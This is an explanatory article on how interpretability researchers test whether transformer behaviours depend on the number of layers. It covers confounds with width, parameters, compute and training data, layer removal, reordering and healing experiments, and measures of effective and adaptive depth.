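# Layer-depth controls in transformer interpretability: testing whether a behaviour depends on the number of layers

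## The attribution problem: depth, width, parameters, compute and data

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers before predicting the next token. Some transformers have three layers and some have more than a hundred. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often want to know whether a behaviour depends on the number of layers. For example, they may ask whether a model can answer a two-step question only because it has enough layers to do one step and then the other.

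A difference in behaviour between a model with many layers and one with few may not be due to depth, because two such models usually differ in other ways too. The deeper one tends to be wider, to have more parameters, to use more compute and to have been trained on different text. Layer-depth controls are experiments that vary the number of layers while holding some of these other factors fixed.

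### Inside a layer

Each token has a running state, a long list of numbers that the layers modify in turn. Researchers call this state the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token, and each layer then does two things to it. The layer's attention block reads the states of this token and of earlier tokens and computes an update, which is how information moves from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward block, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), computes a second update from the token's own state alone. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this out for the common design in which a normalisation step comes before each block:

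state after attention = state + Attention(Norm(state))

state after the layer = state after attention + MLP(Norm(state after attention))

Each layer therefore adds to the state rather than overwriting it. After the last layer, the state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block, and the model converts this sum into a probability for each possible next token. This makes experiments on layers easy to run. An experimenter can run a layer twice, so that it adds to the state twice, or remove it, which omits its two additions but still gives the next layer a vector of the right size.

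Although the layers' outputs are added together, each layer computes its update from the state left by earlier layers, so layer 10 can build on a result from layer 4 but not on one from layer 15. Within one forward pass (a single run of the model from input to prediction), a chain of results in which each depends on the one before can have at most as many links as the model has layers, or twice as many if attention and feed-forward blocks count separately.

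### What else changes with the number of layers

Depth here means the number of layers a token passes through in one forward pass. Width is the size of the vector that carries the token's state. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Compute is the number of floating-point operations, which must be counted separately for training and inference. Training data refers to both the amount of text a model learned from and its content.

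Depth and width together nearly fix the number of weights. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, use a standard count for one layer: 2·d·f + 4·d·a, where d is the width, f is the inner size of the feed-forward block and a is the size of the attention outputs. Most language models have followed the proportions a = d and f = 4d. The feed-forward block then holds 8·d² weights and the attention block 4·d², so a model with L layers has about

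12·L·d²

weights, without its embeddings. Some newer designs change the 12, but the weights in the layers still grow in proportion to depth and to the square of width. Doubling the depth at constant weights means dividing the width by the square root of two, roughly 1.41. Three very different shapes can then come out at the same size:

| Layers | Width | Weights in the layers | One embedding matrix (50,000 tokens) | Operations per token in use, with 2,048 tokens of context |
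|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 51 million | about 805 million |
| 12 | 1,448 | 302 million | 72 million | about 746 million |
| 6 | 2,048 | 302 million | 102 million | about 705 million |

The last two columns show why "the same size" needs a definition. An embedding matrix has one row of length d for every token in the vocabulary, so the wide, shallow model has twice as many embedding weights as the narrow, deep one. Compute also differs. Each weight in the layers requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives about 604 million operations in each of the three models. Comparing a token with its context adds 4·L·d operations for each context token, and L·d is twice as large for 24 layers at width 1,024 as for 6 layers at width 2,048. The models are therefore parameter-matched if embeddings are ignored, but not compute-matched in use, because the deepest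 needs about 14% more operations than the shallowest.

Differences in how parameters and compute are counted have misled people before. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) wrote their own function for counting operations in *Gemstones* because the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per training token) is inaccurate for extreme model shapes. They also note that two well-known scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data, led to conflicting recommendations for model size, and that later work traced most of the conflict to whether embeddings were counted as parameters.

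A model that uses its layers more than once can gain depth without gaining parameters. For such models, it helps to count distinct layers (separate sets of weights) separately from layer passes (applications of a layer). Running the whole stack of the 12-layer model of width 1,448 twice gives each token 24 layer passes and doubles the compute, but the model still has 12 distinct layers and 302 million weights. An ordinary 24-layer model of that width would make the same 24 passes with the same compute, but with 604 million weights. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the additional weights, which no comparison between ordinary models of the same width can do.

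### Three meanings of "depends on the number of layers"

The claim that a behaviour depends on the number of layers may mean that a model trained with fewer layers would lack the behaviour. Testing this requires training a shallower model and deciding whether it should match the deeper one in width, number of weights or compute.

The claim may instead be about whether a trained model needs particular layers when it runs. This can be tested by removing those layers and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it doesn't, that is little evidence about what a shallower model could learn. Training spreads the work over whatever layers are available, so a model trained with twelve layers might do in those twelve the same work that a deeper model spreads over twenty-four.

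The claim may instead be that the task itself needs a certain number of sequential steps. To say where a book's author was born, a model can look up the author and then the birthplace, and the second lookup cannot begin until the first has finished. This kind of claim is hard to establish for natural questions, because a model could also have stored the answer to the combined question and need only one lookup. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before an answer, relaxes the limit on sequential steps because every written token goes back in as input and gets its own forward pass.

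If a task needs more sequential steps than a shallow model's layers can carry out, and the model can't generate intermediate steps as text, then no amount of training will produce the behaviour in that model. But a shallow model's failure to learn a behaviour doesn't show that the task needs that many sequential steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* finds that the loss of language models, their error in predicting the next token, falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar jobs and averaging cancels out part of their error. The average of L independent estimates, each with error variance v, has error variance v/L. If that account is right, a model trained with half the layers would predict worse and might well lose some behaviour that requires good predictions, even though no layer needed another layer's result.

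### The regression over 132 released models

In a paper mostly about what the layers of trained models do, Csordás and colleagues plotted performance against number of layers for 132 base models (models without later tuning to follow instructions) from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Deeper models generally did better. Because deeper models also tend to be larger, they fitted a linear regression with three predictors: depth, width and the width of the feed-forward blocks. Depth was highly significant (p < 0.0001), and the result held when they rescaled the predictors and when they added model family as a grouping factor. They left out the total number of parameters, saying that it correlates highly with the other three predictors. They interpret the result causally, writing that it seems clear that "making models deeper does make them better".

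If depth and width had increased in lockstep across the 132 models, the regression could not have separated their effects, and depth would probably not have reached that level of significance. Some of the models must therefore be deeper than others of similar width, and those deeper models tend to score higher. But their additional layers also add parameters and compute.

If width stays fixed and the model gains a layer, it also gains 12·d² weights and the compute to run them. A depth coefficient in a regression that controls for width is therefore the joint effect of a longer stack and a bigger model. A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that layers help only by adding weights, so that a model's score is s·log N, where N = 12·L·d². Written out, that is

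score = s·log L + 2s·log d + constant

and a regression on the logarithms of depth and width will find a positive depth coefficient, s, which will be as significant as one likes given enough models. Yet in this imaginary case two models with equal weights always score the same, whatever their depth.

The sizes of the coefficients would expose the problem. Call the depth coefficient a and the width coefficient b. At constant weights, width shrinks as the square root of depth grows, so the effect of depth is a − b/2. That comes to zero in the imaginary case, and it can be negative even when a is large and positive. A p-value for a does not settle the sign of a − b/2, and the preprint gives the p-value without the coefficients. (The real regression has feed-forward width as a third predictor. If the feed-forward blocks keep their usual proportions, b is just the sum of the two width coefficients.)

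For models with standard proportions, log N is exactly log L plus twice log d plus a constant, where N is total parameters, L is depth and d is width. A regression therefore cannot estimate separate effects for all three, however many such models it includes. An analyst has to choose which quantity may vary along with depth. It is legitimate to measure the effect of depth at fixed width or at fixed parameters, but these are different effects, and only the second removes the advantage of size.

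Training data is not among the predictors. Many developers release a model's weights but say little about the text it was trained on, so outside analysts often cannot match models on data. Grouping models by family helps account for what the members share, such as a corpus or a skilled team, but not for differences within a family, for instance if a developer trains its larger models on more text.

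*From Parameters to Performance* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. It is another regression study of released models, and its variables include layers, width, feed-forward size and the number of attention heads. The strongest correlates of benchmark performance were model size and release date. Release date is presumably a proxy for more text, cleaner text and better training recipes. If the newer models on the leaderboard also happened to be deeper for their width, a regression that included neither release date nor training data would attribute some of these improvements to depth. The three predictors are not enough to tell whether this happened.

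### Why released models line up

Released models have such similar shapes that they offer little variation to study. When McLeish and colleagues plotted width against depth for industry models and for the models in earlier scaling studies, most fell along a single line.

Good engineering may be enough to produce that line. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) includes a derivation in which one part of the loss shrinks as a model gets wider and another part shrinks as it gets deeper. In the simplest version,

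loss = E + A/d + B/L

where A and B are constants and E covers everything that does not depend on shape. With the number of weights fixed, a very deep model is too narrow and a very wide one too shallow, and exactly one shape in between is best. It has a ratio of width to depth of A/(2B). The total number of weights does not appear in that ratio, so developers who choose well at every size will produce models with the same proportions, in which width and depth both grow as the cube root of the number of weights. The formula is an idealisation: feed-forward proportions, the amount of data and the details of optimisation can each move the best shape, as the paper itself notes.

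When width grows in proportion to depth, the effects of depth, width and parameter count cannot be separated, because a model with twice the layers is also twice as wide and has eight times the weights. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the problem, though depth is not its subject. The study tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character believes something untrue, and regressed their accuracy on the logarithm of parameters, the logarithm of training tokens and whether the model was instruction-tuned. The three predictors explained 44% of the variance. Only the coefficient on parameters was significant, with each tenfold increase in parameters associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy.

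Suppose all 41 models had sat exactly on a width–depth line. Ten times the layers would then mean a thousand times the weights. The same analysis with depth in place of parameters would have fitted the data equally well and given an estimate of 24 points per tenfold increase in depth, so the analyst would have attributed the effect to whichever measure of size they entered.

### Suites that fix the data

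Some groups train whole families of models for research on controlled data. The best known is probably Pythia, with sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on an open text collection called the Pile. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses Pythia together with a later extension that repeats the training of each size up to 410 million parameters nine more times from different random seeds. The repeats show how far two models of identical shape can differ by chance, and a gap between a deep and a shallow model that is no bigger than that is not evidence that depth matters. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* provides baselines for comparing datasets, with models in four sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on budgets of 50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Researchers can use them to see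 how much the training text matters when the architecture is fixed.

The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, but their depth and width still largely grow together. McLeish and colleagues deliberately varied the ratio of width to depth in their Gemstones models. The 22 models range from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with 11 widths between 256 and 3,072 and 18 depths between 3 and 80. Each was trained on 350 billion tokens of the same corpus, Dolma 1.7. The models come in groups, with parameter counts within 5% of each group's target. At the larger sizes, each group has one model of conventional proportions, one unusually wide model and one unusually deep one.

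The three models with about 1 billion parameters have 8 layers at width 2,560, 18 layers at width 1,792 and 36 layers at width 1,280. At roughly equal training compute, average benchmark accuracy rose with depth. The same pattern appeared among smaller models and in the 2-billion-parameter group. This is much better evidence than the leaderboard regression, since neither training text nor model size can explain the ranking.

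The remedy is still partial. At a fixed budget every deeper model is also narrower, so the experiment compares whole shapes, and an 8-layer model could fall behind because its proportions are bad for training, even if eight layers are enough for the tasks. McLeish and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate by a rule meant to carry over between shapes, and the comparison is unfair if that rule suits some shapes better than others. The result also depends on whether the budget is counted in operations or GPU hours. Deep models reached a given loss with fewer operations, but wide models reached it in fewer GPU hours, probably, the researchers think, because of how they had split the training across machines. Finally, average benchmark accuracy bears only on the claim about training, not on whether the 36-layer model uses its additional layers for longer chains of dependent steps.

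### Four controls

A researcher can test whether a behaviour depends on the number of layers by changing how many layers a trained model runs. Layer removal replaces one or more layers with the identity, so that the state passes through them unchanged. Layer repetition runs one or more layers more than once with the same weights. Both risk producing off-distribution states, which are internal states that no ordinary input would produce. Two other designs involve training new models. One trains models of equal size that trade depth for width. The other trains a looped model, which applies some of its layers several times in both training and use, and compares it with an unlooped twin, the same model trained without the loop on the same data for the same number of steps.

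Actual studies often depart from these pure forms. Csordás and colleagues skip a layer and change nothing else, whereas Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove layers and then "heal" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning, which also changes the remaining weights. Petty and colleagues compensate for additional layers by shrinking the feed-forward blocks, while keeping the residual stream and the attention blocks the same size. This rules out a difference in attention capacity, but it also means that their models do not vary in width as defined above. Csordás and colleagues also compare an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, which reuses its layers but differs from the ordinary model in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse.

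None of the four designs shows by itself that a behaviour needs a given number of sequential steps. Showing this requires a task with a proven minimum depth.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary | The claim it tests most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer removal | The remaining weights, the width, the training data and the training run | Distinct layers, layer passes, weights in use and compute in use; later layers may receive off-distribution states | This trained model needs these layers when it runs |
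| Layer repetition | All weights, the width, the training data and the training run | Layer passes and compute in use; repeated and later layers may receive off-distribution states | This trained model does better, or worse, with more passes through layers it already has |
| Depth traded for width | The number of trained weights, the training data and the training steps | Depth, width or feed-forward size, the learned values of all weights, and to some extent compute | A model of the same size trained with fewer layers would lack the behaviour |
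| Trained loop, against an unlooped twin | Distinct layers, the number of weights, the width, the training data and the training steps | Layer passes, compute in training and in use, and the learned values of all weights | A model trained with fewer layer passes would lack the behaviour |

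## Removing layers from a trained model

Layer removal requires no training, so it takes the least compute of the four controls. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model needs layers 20 to 23 to answer arithmetic questions. She first measures the intact model's accuracy on a set of questions. She then feeds the output of layer 19 directly into layer 24 and tests the model on the same questions again.

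A fall in accuracy doesn't yet show anything particular about layers 20 to 23, because removing any four layers might have done harm. The researcher therefore repeats the run with the other blocks of four consecutive layers, of which a 32-layer model has 28, and compares the damage. She should also measure something besides arithmetic, such as the loss on ordinary text. If removing the block ruins arithmetic and text prediction alike, the model may well need the block, but the block has no special connection with arithmetic.

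Removing layers from a trained model shows only whether that model needs those layers for the behaviour. The result doesn't carry over to a model trained from the start with the smaller number of layers, or to larger removals. A model may keep the behaviour when either layer 20 or layer 21 is removed but lose it when both are, since each layer may be able to compensate for the loss of the other.

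Gromov and colleagues spell out why removal should do harm in the first place. Write x(ℓ) for the state that layer ℓ normally receives and f_ℓ(x(ℓ)) for what the layer adds to it. If the researcher removes the layer before it, layer ℓ receives the older state x(ℓ−1) instead, and the state after it becomes

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ−1))

The removed layer's own addition is missing, and layer ℓ also computes its addition from the wrong input, as does every layer after it. The harm should be small if the removed layer barely changed the state, and smaller for deep layers than for shallow ones, because fewer layers follow them. (Off-distribution states can exaggerate the harm and self-repair can hide it.)

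### From image classifiers to language models

The method comes from computer vision. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained an image classifier with 54 blocks, each of which adds its output to a running state much as a transformer layer does. They then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Most deletions had no noticeable effect, except that deleting a block that reduces the image's resolution did modest harm. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Deleting any single layer of that network reduced its accuracy to chance.

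Veit and colleagues based their explanation on the number of paths through the network. Information can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error rate was only around 0.2. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, and also as they swapped more pairs of blocks. They concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and that its members don't depend strongly on one another.

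The smooth rise in error is better evidence for this than the path count. Each block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of what earlier blocks have added, so the final output doesn't split into one independent contribution per path.

Language models were similarly robust. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without any fine-tuning. Models with more layers were more robust. From these and other experiments on eight models, Lad et al. proposed four stages of processing. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into representations of larger units. The next build up features relevant to the task and to the people or things in the text. In the second half, states come to resemble predictions of particular words, and the last layer removes features that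 only add noise to the prediction. If this account is right, the damage from removing a block should depend on which stage the block belongs to, which is another reason to compare it with blocks elsewhere in the model.

### Swapping, reversing and running in parallel

Removing a layer takes away what it adds to the residual stream and also changes the input to later layers. Reordering layers keeps every layer's addition and changes only the inputs, so comparing the two helps distinguish whether a behaviour depends on a layer's output or on the order of the layers.

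Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly on Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers), an older model that processes text in both directions. They left the first and last few layers unchanged and altered progressively more of the middle layers.

| Change to the middle layers | What happens to their additions | What each layer receives |
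|---|---|---|
| Removal | All are lost | Nothing; the state goes straight to the final layers |
| Reversed or random order | All are kept | A state that other layers have modified in an unfamiliar order |
| Parallel running | All are kept, but averaged | The same state as every other middle layer |
| Copies of the centre layer | The centre layer's addition replaces the rest | A state that the centre layer has already modified |

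Removing layers did more damage than running them in parallel, which did more than reversing their order. A random order did less damage than reversal, perhaps because it leaves some pairs of layers in their original sequence. Using copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage and quickly reduced the model to guessing, so an unsuitable layer can apparently do more harm than a missing one. Sun and colleagues infer that the middle layers work on states in a common format but do different things to them.

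Running layers in parallel is the most informative of these changes for questions about depth. When ten of 32 layers run side by side, none of the ten can build on another's result, and the longest possible chain of dependent layers shrinks from 32 to 23. As more layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on most benchmarks. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, where it dropped much faster. Across most of the changes, scores fell more on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions, than on tests of common sense such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. This would be expected if maths problems require layers to build on one another's results and common-sense questions mostly don't.

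Running M layers in parallel and averaging their outputs removes their sequence, but it also shrinks each layer's addition to 1/M of its usual size. Sun and colleagues found that feeding the averaged output back through the same parallel layers several times improved performance, and that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to M. Restoring the additions to their usual size would also take about M rounds, so some of the damage may have come from the averaging. But the extra rounds also bring back sequence, since in the second round every layer can use what the others added in the first.

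### Which abilities survive

Two pruning studies of 2024 removed larger numbers of layers and tested more abilities. Both chose layers by how little they change the state. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and its output, a measure that is zero if the layer leaves the direction of the state alone. They then remove the layers with the lowest scores. Gromov and colleagues look for a whole block. For a block of n layers starting at layer ℓ, they compute the angle between the state going in and the state coming out, at the last token of a text,

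distance = (1/π) · arccos( x(ℓ)·x(ℓ+n) / (‖x(ℓ)‖ ‖x(ℓ+n)‖) )

average it over many texts, and remove the block with the smallest distance. In most models that block lies deep in the network but excludes the final layer.

Removing layers harmed performance on knowledge questions least. Gromov and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The Llama-2 models stayed near their original accuracy until 45–55% of layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Mistral-7B reached that point at about 35%, Phi-2 at 25% and the Qwen models at 20%. These figures are for models that were fine-tuned after removal, a step called healing, though the curves without it look similar. Results on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, followed the same pattern.

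Men and colleagues did not fine-tune in their main experiments. The table gives some of their scores for Llama2-7B without nine of its 32 layers and Llama2-13B without ten of its 40. The "lead kept" columns, calculated from those scores, show the share of each model's lead over random guessing that remained.

| Benchmark | Guessing | 7B, intact → pruned | Lead kept | 13B, intact → pruned | Lead kept |
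|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 93% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 99% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 25 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 61% | 74.8 → 66.6 | 84% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 77.9 → 66.4 | 59% | 79.7 → 73.5 | 79% |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 0 | 19.4 → 0.7 | 3% | 23.5 → 17.6 | 75% |
| CMNLI (Chinese inference) | 33 | 33.0 → 33.0 | none to lose | 33.0 → 33.0 | none to lose |

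The paper's headline figure, that the pruned 7B model retains 86% of its performance, is an average over 13 benchmarks, including some, such as CMNLI, on which the intact model scored at chance level. A removal study can show that a model doesn't need certain layers for a task only if the intact model could do the task. The paper also gives two MMLU scores for the pruned 13B model, 52.2 in the introduction and 54.69 in the results table.

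MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, can also miss a large decline in a model's ability to predict text. Removing nine layers from a compressed version of Llama2-7B barely changed its MMLU score (43.2 before and 43.4 after) but raised its perplexity from 8 to 41. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 41 corresponds roughly to choosing among 41 equally likely tokens.

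Pruning also hurt mathematics most in the experiments of Gromov and colleagues. Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K with any amount of pruning. This might be because the model has to write out a whole solution, which lets small errors accumulate. If each token had a 99% chance of being right after pruning, a 100-token solution would be entirely right only 37% of the time. Men and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the collapse on XSum. Gromov and colleagues tested the idea by having the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again held steady until a large share of the layers was gone. They also found that accuracy on HellaSwag, which requires no writing, declined as immediately as on GSM8K. They take these results as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge.

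Sun and colleagues count HellaSwag among the robust tasks, while Gromov and colleagues count it among the fragile ones. The two studies used models of different sizes and removed different layers, with Sun and colleagues taking them from the middle and Gromov and colleagues mostly from the deeper part. They also used "robust" differently, to mean less fragile than GSM8K in the first study and flat until a threshold in the second. Which layers look dispensable may also depend on the test used to select them. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, cites 2026 work by Kim and colleagues in which the apparent redundancy of layers in Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the objective used to measure it. A claim that a model has redundant layers therefore has to specify the behaviour.

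### Healing

After removing a block, Gromov and colleagues fine-tuned the remaining model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text using QLoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. In one variant, Men and colleagues replaced the removed layers with small feed-forward networks and retrained the model. This raised the 7B model's average score from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with 47.8 for the intact model. Its XSum score rose only from 0.7 to 4.9.

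Removing layers tests whether the trained model needs them as it stands, while fine-tuning the model after removal, known as healing, tests whether the remaining layers can take over with a little adjustment. The difference is largest for a simple recipe that Gromov and colleagues tried, which removes the deepest layers except the last. Accuracy on question-answering fell rapidly towards guessing without healing, but with healing the recipe did nearly as well as their more careful method of choosing which block to remove. The model therefore needs those deep layers as it stands, but the remaining layers can mostly take over after fine-tuning.

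The researchers conclude that healing repairs the join between the layers on either side of the gap and doesn't teach the model anything new. For knowledge, the amount of text used supports them. Llama 2 was trained on more than two trillion tokens, and the 328 million used for healing are less than 0.02% of that, which seems far too few to relearn the knowledge an exam tests. But they may be enough to teach the remaining layers to use what they already hold in a different way, in which case the healed model no longer works quite as the original did.

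If an ability is still missing after the model has been healed by fine-tuning, that is somewhat better evidence that the ability needs the removed layers than its loss immediately after removal, because a mismatch between the newly joined layers can't be the whole explanation. But a model that doesn't recover its arithmetic after fine-tuning on web text might do so if the text included more arithmetic. Fine-tuning the intact model on the same text would be a further control, since any general benefit of the additional training would then appear in both models.

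Without healing, the loss on ordinary text rose sharply at about the same point at which MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily through that point, even though MMLU accuracy still collapsed.

### What later layers do without the missing result

Benchmark scores show whether the final answer changed. They don't show whether any later layer was using the removed layer's result, which is the more direct question about depth. In the paper that also contains the regression over 132 models, Csordás and colleagues measured this inside the network, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran a prompt through the intact model and recorded the state h at every layer. They ran it again with layer s skipped and recorded the new states, h′. For each later layer l they then computed

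relative change = ‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h′(l+1) − h′(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

Layer l adds h(l+1) − h(l) to the state, and the formula compares this addition in the two runs. A value of 0 means that layer l added the same thing with and without layer s, and a value of 1 means that the change in its addition was as large as the addition itself. They took the maximum over all tokens and prompts, reasoning that a model may need some deep computations only rarely.

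Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had much less effect on what later layers added than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's output about as much. The late layers thus seem to contribute to the prediction without building on one another, somewhat like the ensemble that Veit and colleagues described in image classifiers.

The researchers then tested whether a layer's work on one token helps the model with the tokens that follow. They picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured the change only after it. Layers in the second half now had barely any effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline is inevitable, because what layer 75 of 80 adds at one position can reach later positions only through the attention blocks of the five layers above it. But that would produce a gradual decline, whereas the effect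 drops near the middle of the network.

A different method, the logit lens, gave consistent results. It applies the model's output step to the state after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. From about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B onwards, these early predictions became steadily more like the final one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the next token.

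Unless the paper states otherwise, its results come from only ten random GSM8K problems. Taking the maximum makes the low values more convincing, because one token in one prompt would have been enough to raise them. But no statistic can reveal a mechanism that these ten problems don't use. The pattern recurred in Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters and, less strongly, in two smaller Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to work separately until about layer 40, after which the later layers drew on nearly all the layers before them.

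### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results within one forward pass, problems with more steps should use more of its layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. They measured the importance e(l) of each layer by how much skipping it affected later layers at future tokens, and averaged the layer numbers with these weights:

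depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score didn't rise with the labelled difficulty of competition problems from the MATH dataset or with the number of hops in questions from MQuAKE. The test used 20 examples for each difficulty level and each number of hops.

The depth score is the average position of the layers a model relies on, so it can miss a change in how many layers the model uses. Suppose an easy question relies equally on layers 10 and 30, and a hard one relies equally on layers 10, 20 and 30. Both get a depth score of 20, although the hard question uses one more layer. A score that stays the same as problems get harder is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't rely more on later layers, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use more layers.

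In a second test, the researchers replaced one token's state at a given layer with an average, uninformative state and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, later layers were still using information from that token. For simple arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in the problem stopped mattering together, at about the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the sum in order, the later numbers should have mattered until later layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

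One study tested whether deeper models compute anything that shallower ones don't by comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the deep model's state from the shallow model's. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up the small model best predicted the state halfway up the large one. The researchers infer that the deep model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

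This is suggestive, but it comes from a single pair of models, as the researchers point out. The diagonal pattern also shows only where the predictions are best, not how complete they are. Any new computation in the deeper model would be in the part of its states that the maps fail to predict, so it could exist even if the rest of the states followed the diagonal pattern.

The clearest exceptions in the study were small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and MoEUT models, which reuse their layers, with about 244 million parameters each. Some models learned to predict both questions and answers, and others only answers. The researchers report that all of these models used more depth for later steps of a computation, but the evidence is four worked examples, one of which the models answered wrongly. The claim is also weaker in the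 figure captions than in the text. According to the captions, the ordinary transformer that learned to predict both questions and answers left the second half of its layers largely unused, much as the large language models did. The version that learned only answers used considerably more of its layers. It was also more accurate on one set of longer multiplication and division problems, at 48% against 41%. The training objective therefore seems to affect how many layers a model relies on, even when the architecture is unchanged.

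### The case against adaptive depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides repeating the layer-skipping tests, they introduced three numerical definitions of effective depth:

- the layer at which additions to the state switch from mostly erasing what is there to mostly reinforcing it, as measured by cosine similarity
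- the layer at which the logit lens has come halfway to the final prediction, measured by KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions)
- the layer at which the five likeliest tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

The researchers divided each value by the number of layers to get a ratio. Under the first definition, the ratio on GSM8K was 0.61 for the 1.5B model, 0.43 for the 7B, 0.65 for the 14B and 0.73 for the 32B. They describe the ratio as stable across model sizes, which fits the HellaSwag results (0.61, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.69) better than the GSM8K results. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so comparing them varies the width but not the depth.

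Versions of these models trained to write long chains of thought showed no consistent increase in effective depth, so their improvement in reasoning presumably comes from writing more tokens. Task difficulty also made little difference. For the 14B base model, effective depth under the first definition was layer 27 on HellaSwag and layer 30 on both GSM8K and AIME24, a set of high-school contest problems.

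The three definitions give quite different estimates of how much of a model is in use. For the 14B base model on GSM8K, the ratios are 0.65, 0.85 and 0.96. By the second definition, one of the long-reasoning models had an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24, a variation that can hardly reflect how the model works. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. None of the three definitions tests, as removal does, whether the model could do without the layers past the threshold.

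### Evidence from family stories

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure the same thing under tighter control. They generated short stories about family relations. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must supply "daughter" as Elizabeth's relation to Michael. The stories ran from 2 to 10 hops, with 100 test stories for each length. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out in the forward passes over the story, without writing down intermediate steps.

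They applied the logit lens at the last token to see at which layer the right answer appeared. In most of the smaller pretrained models, accuracy was poor and began to rise at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

They also traced how information moves between tokens, a method called causal patching. They changed one relation in a story, for instance "brother" to "father", which changed the model's answer. Then they ran the changed story again, but at one layer and one token they inserted the state from the original story. If this brought back the original answer, that state carried the relevant information. They measured the effect by the gap between the model's scores for the original and the new answer:

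recovery = (gap after patching − gap in changed story) / (gap in original story − gap in changed story)

A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original preference, and negative values count as 0. In longer stories, information left the changed token at earlier layers. On average it also reached the final token earlier, but this second result did not reappear in stories with a wider range of relations. The patching results use at most 30 stories per condition, and include stories that the model answered wrongly, provided its answer changed.

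Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence of adaptive depth in pretrained models. Their design can't separate the effect of more hops from the effect of longer text, because the stories contain no irrelevant sentences and so get longer as hops are added. Information might move earlier only because the text is longer. Adding irrelevant sentences to the two-hop stories would help separate the two effects.

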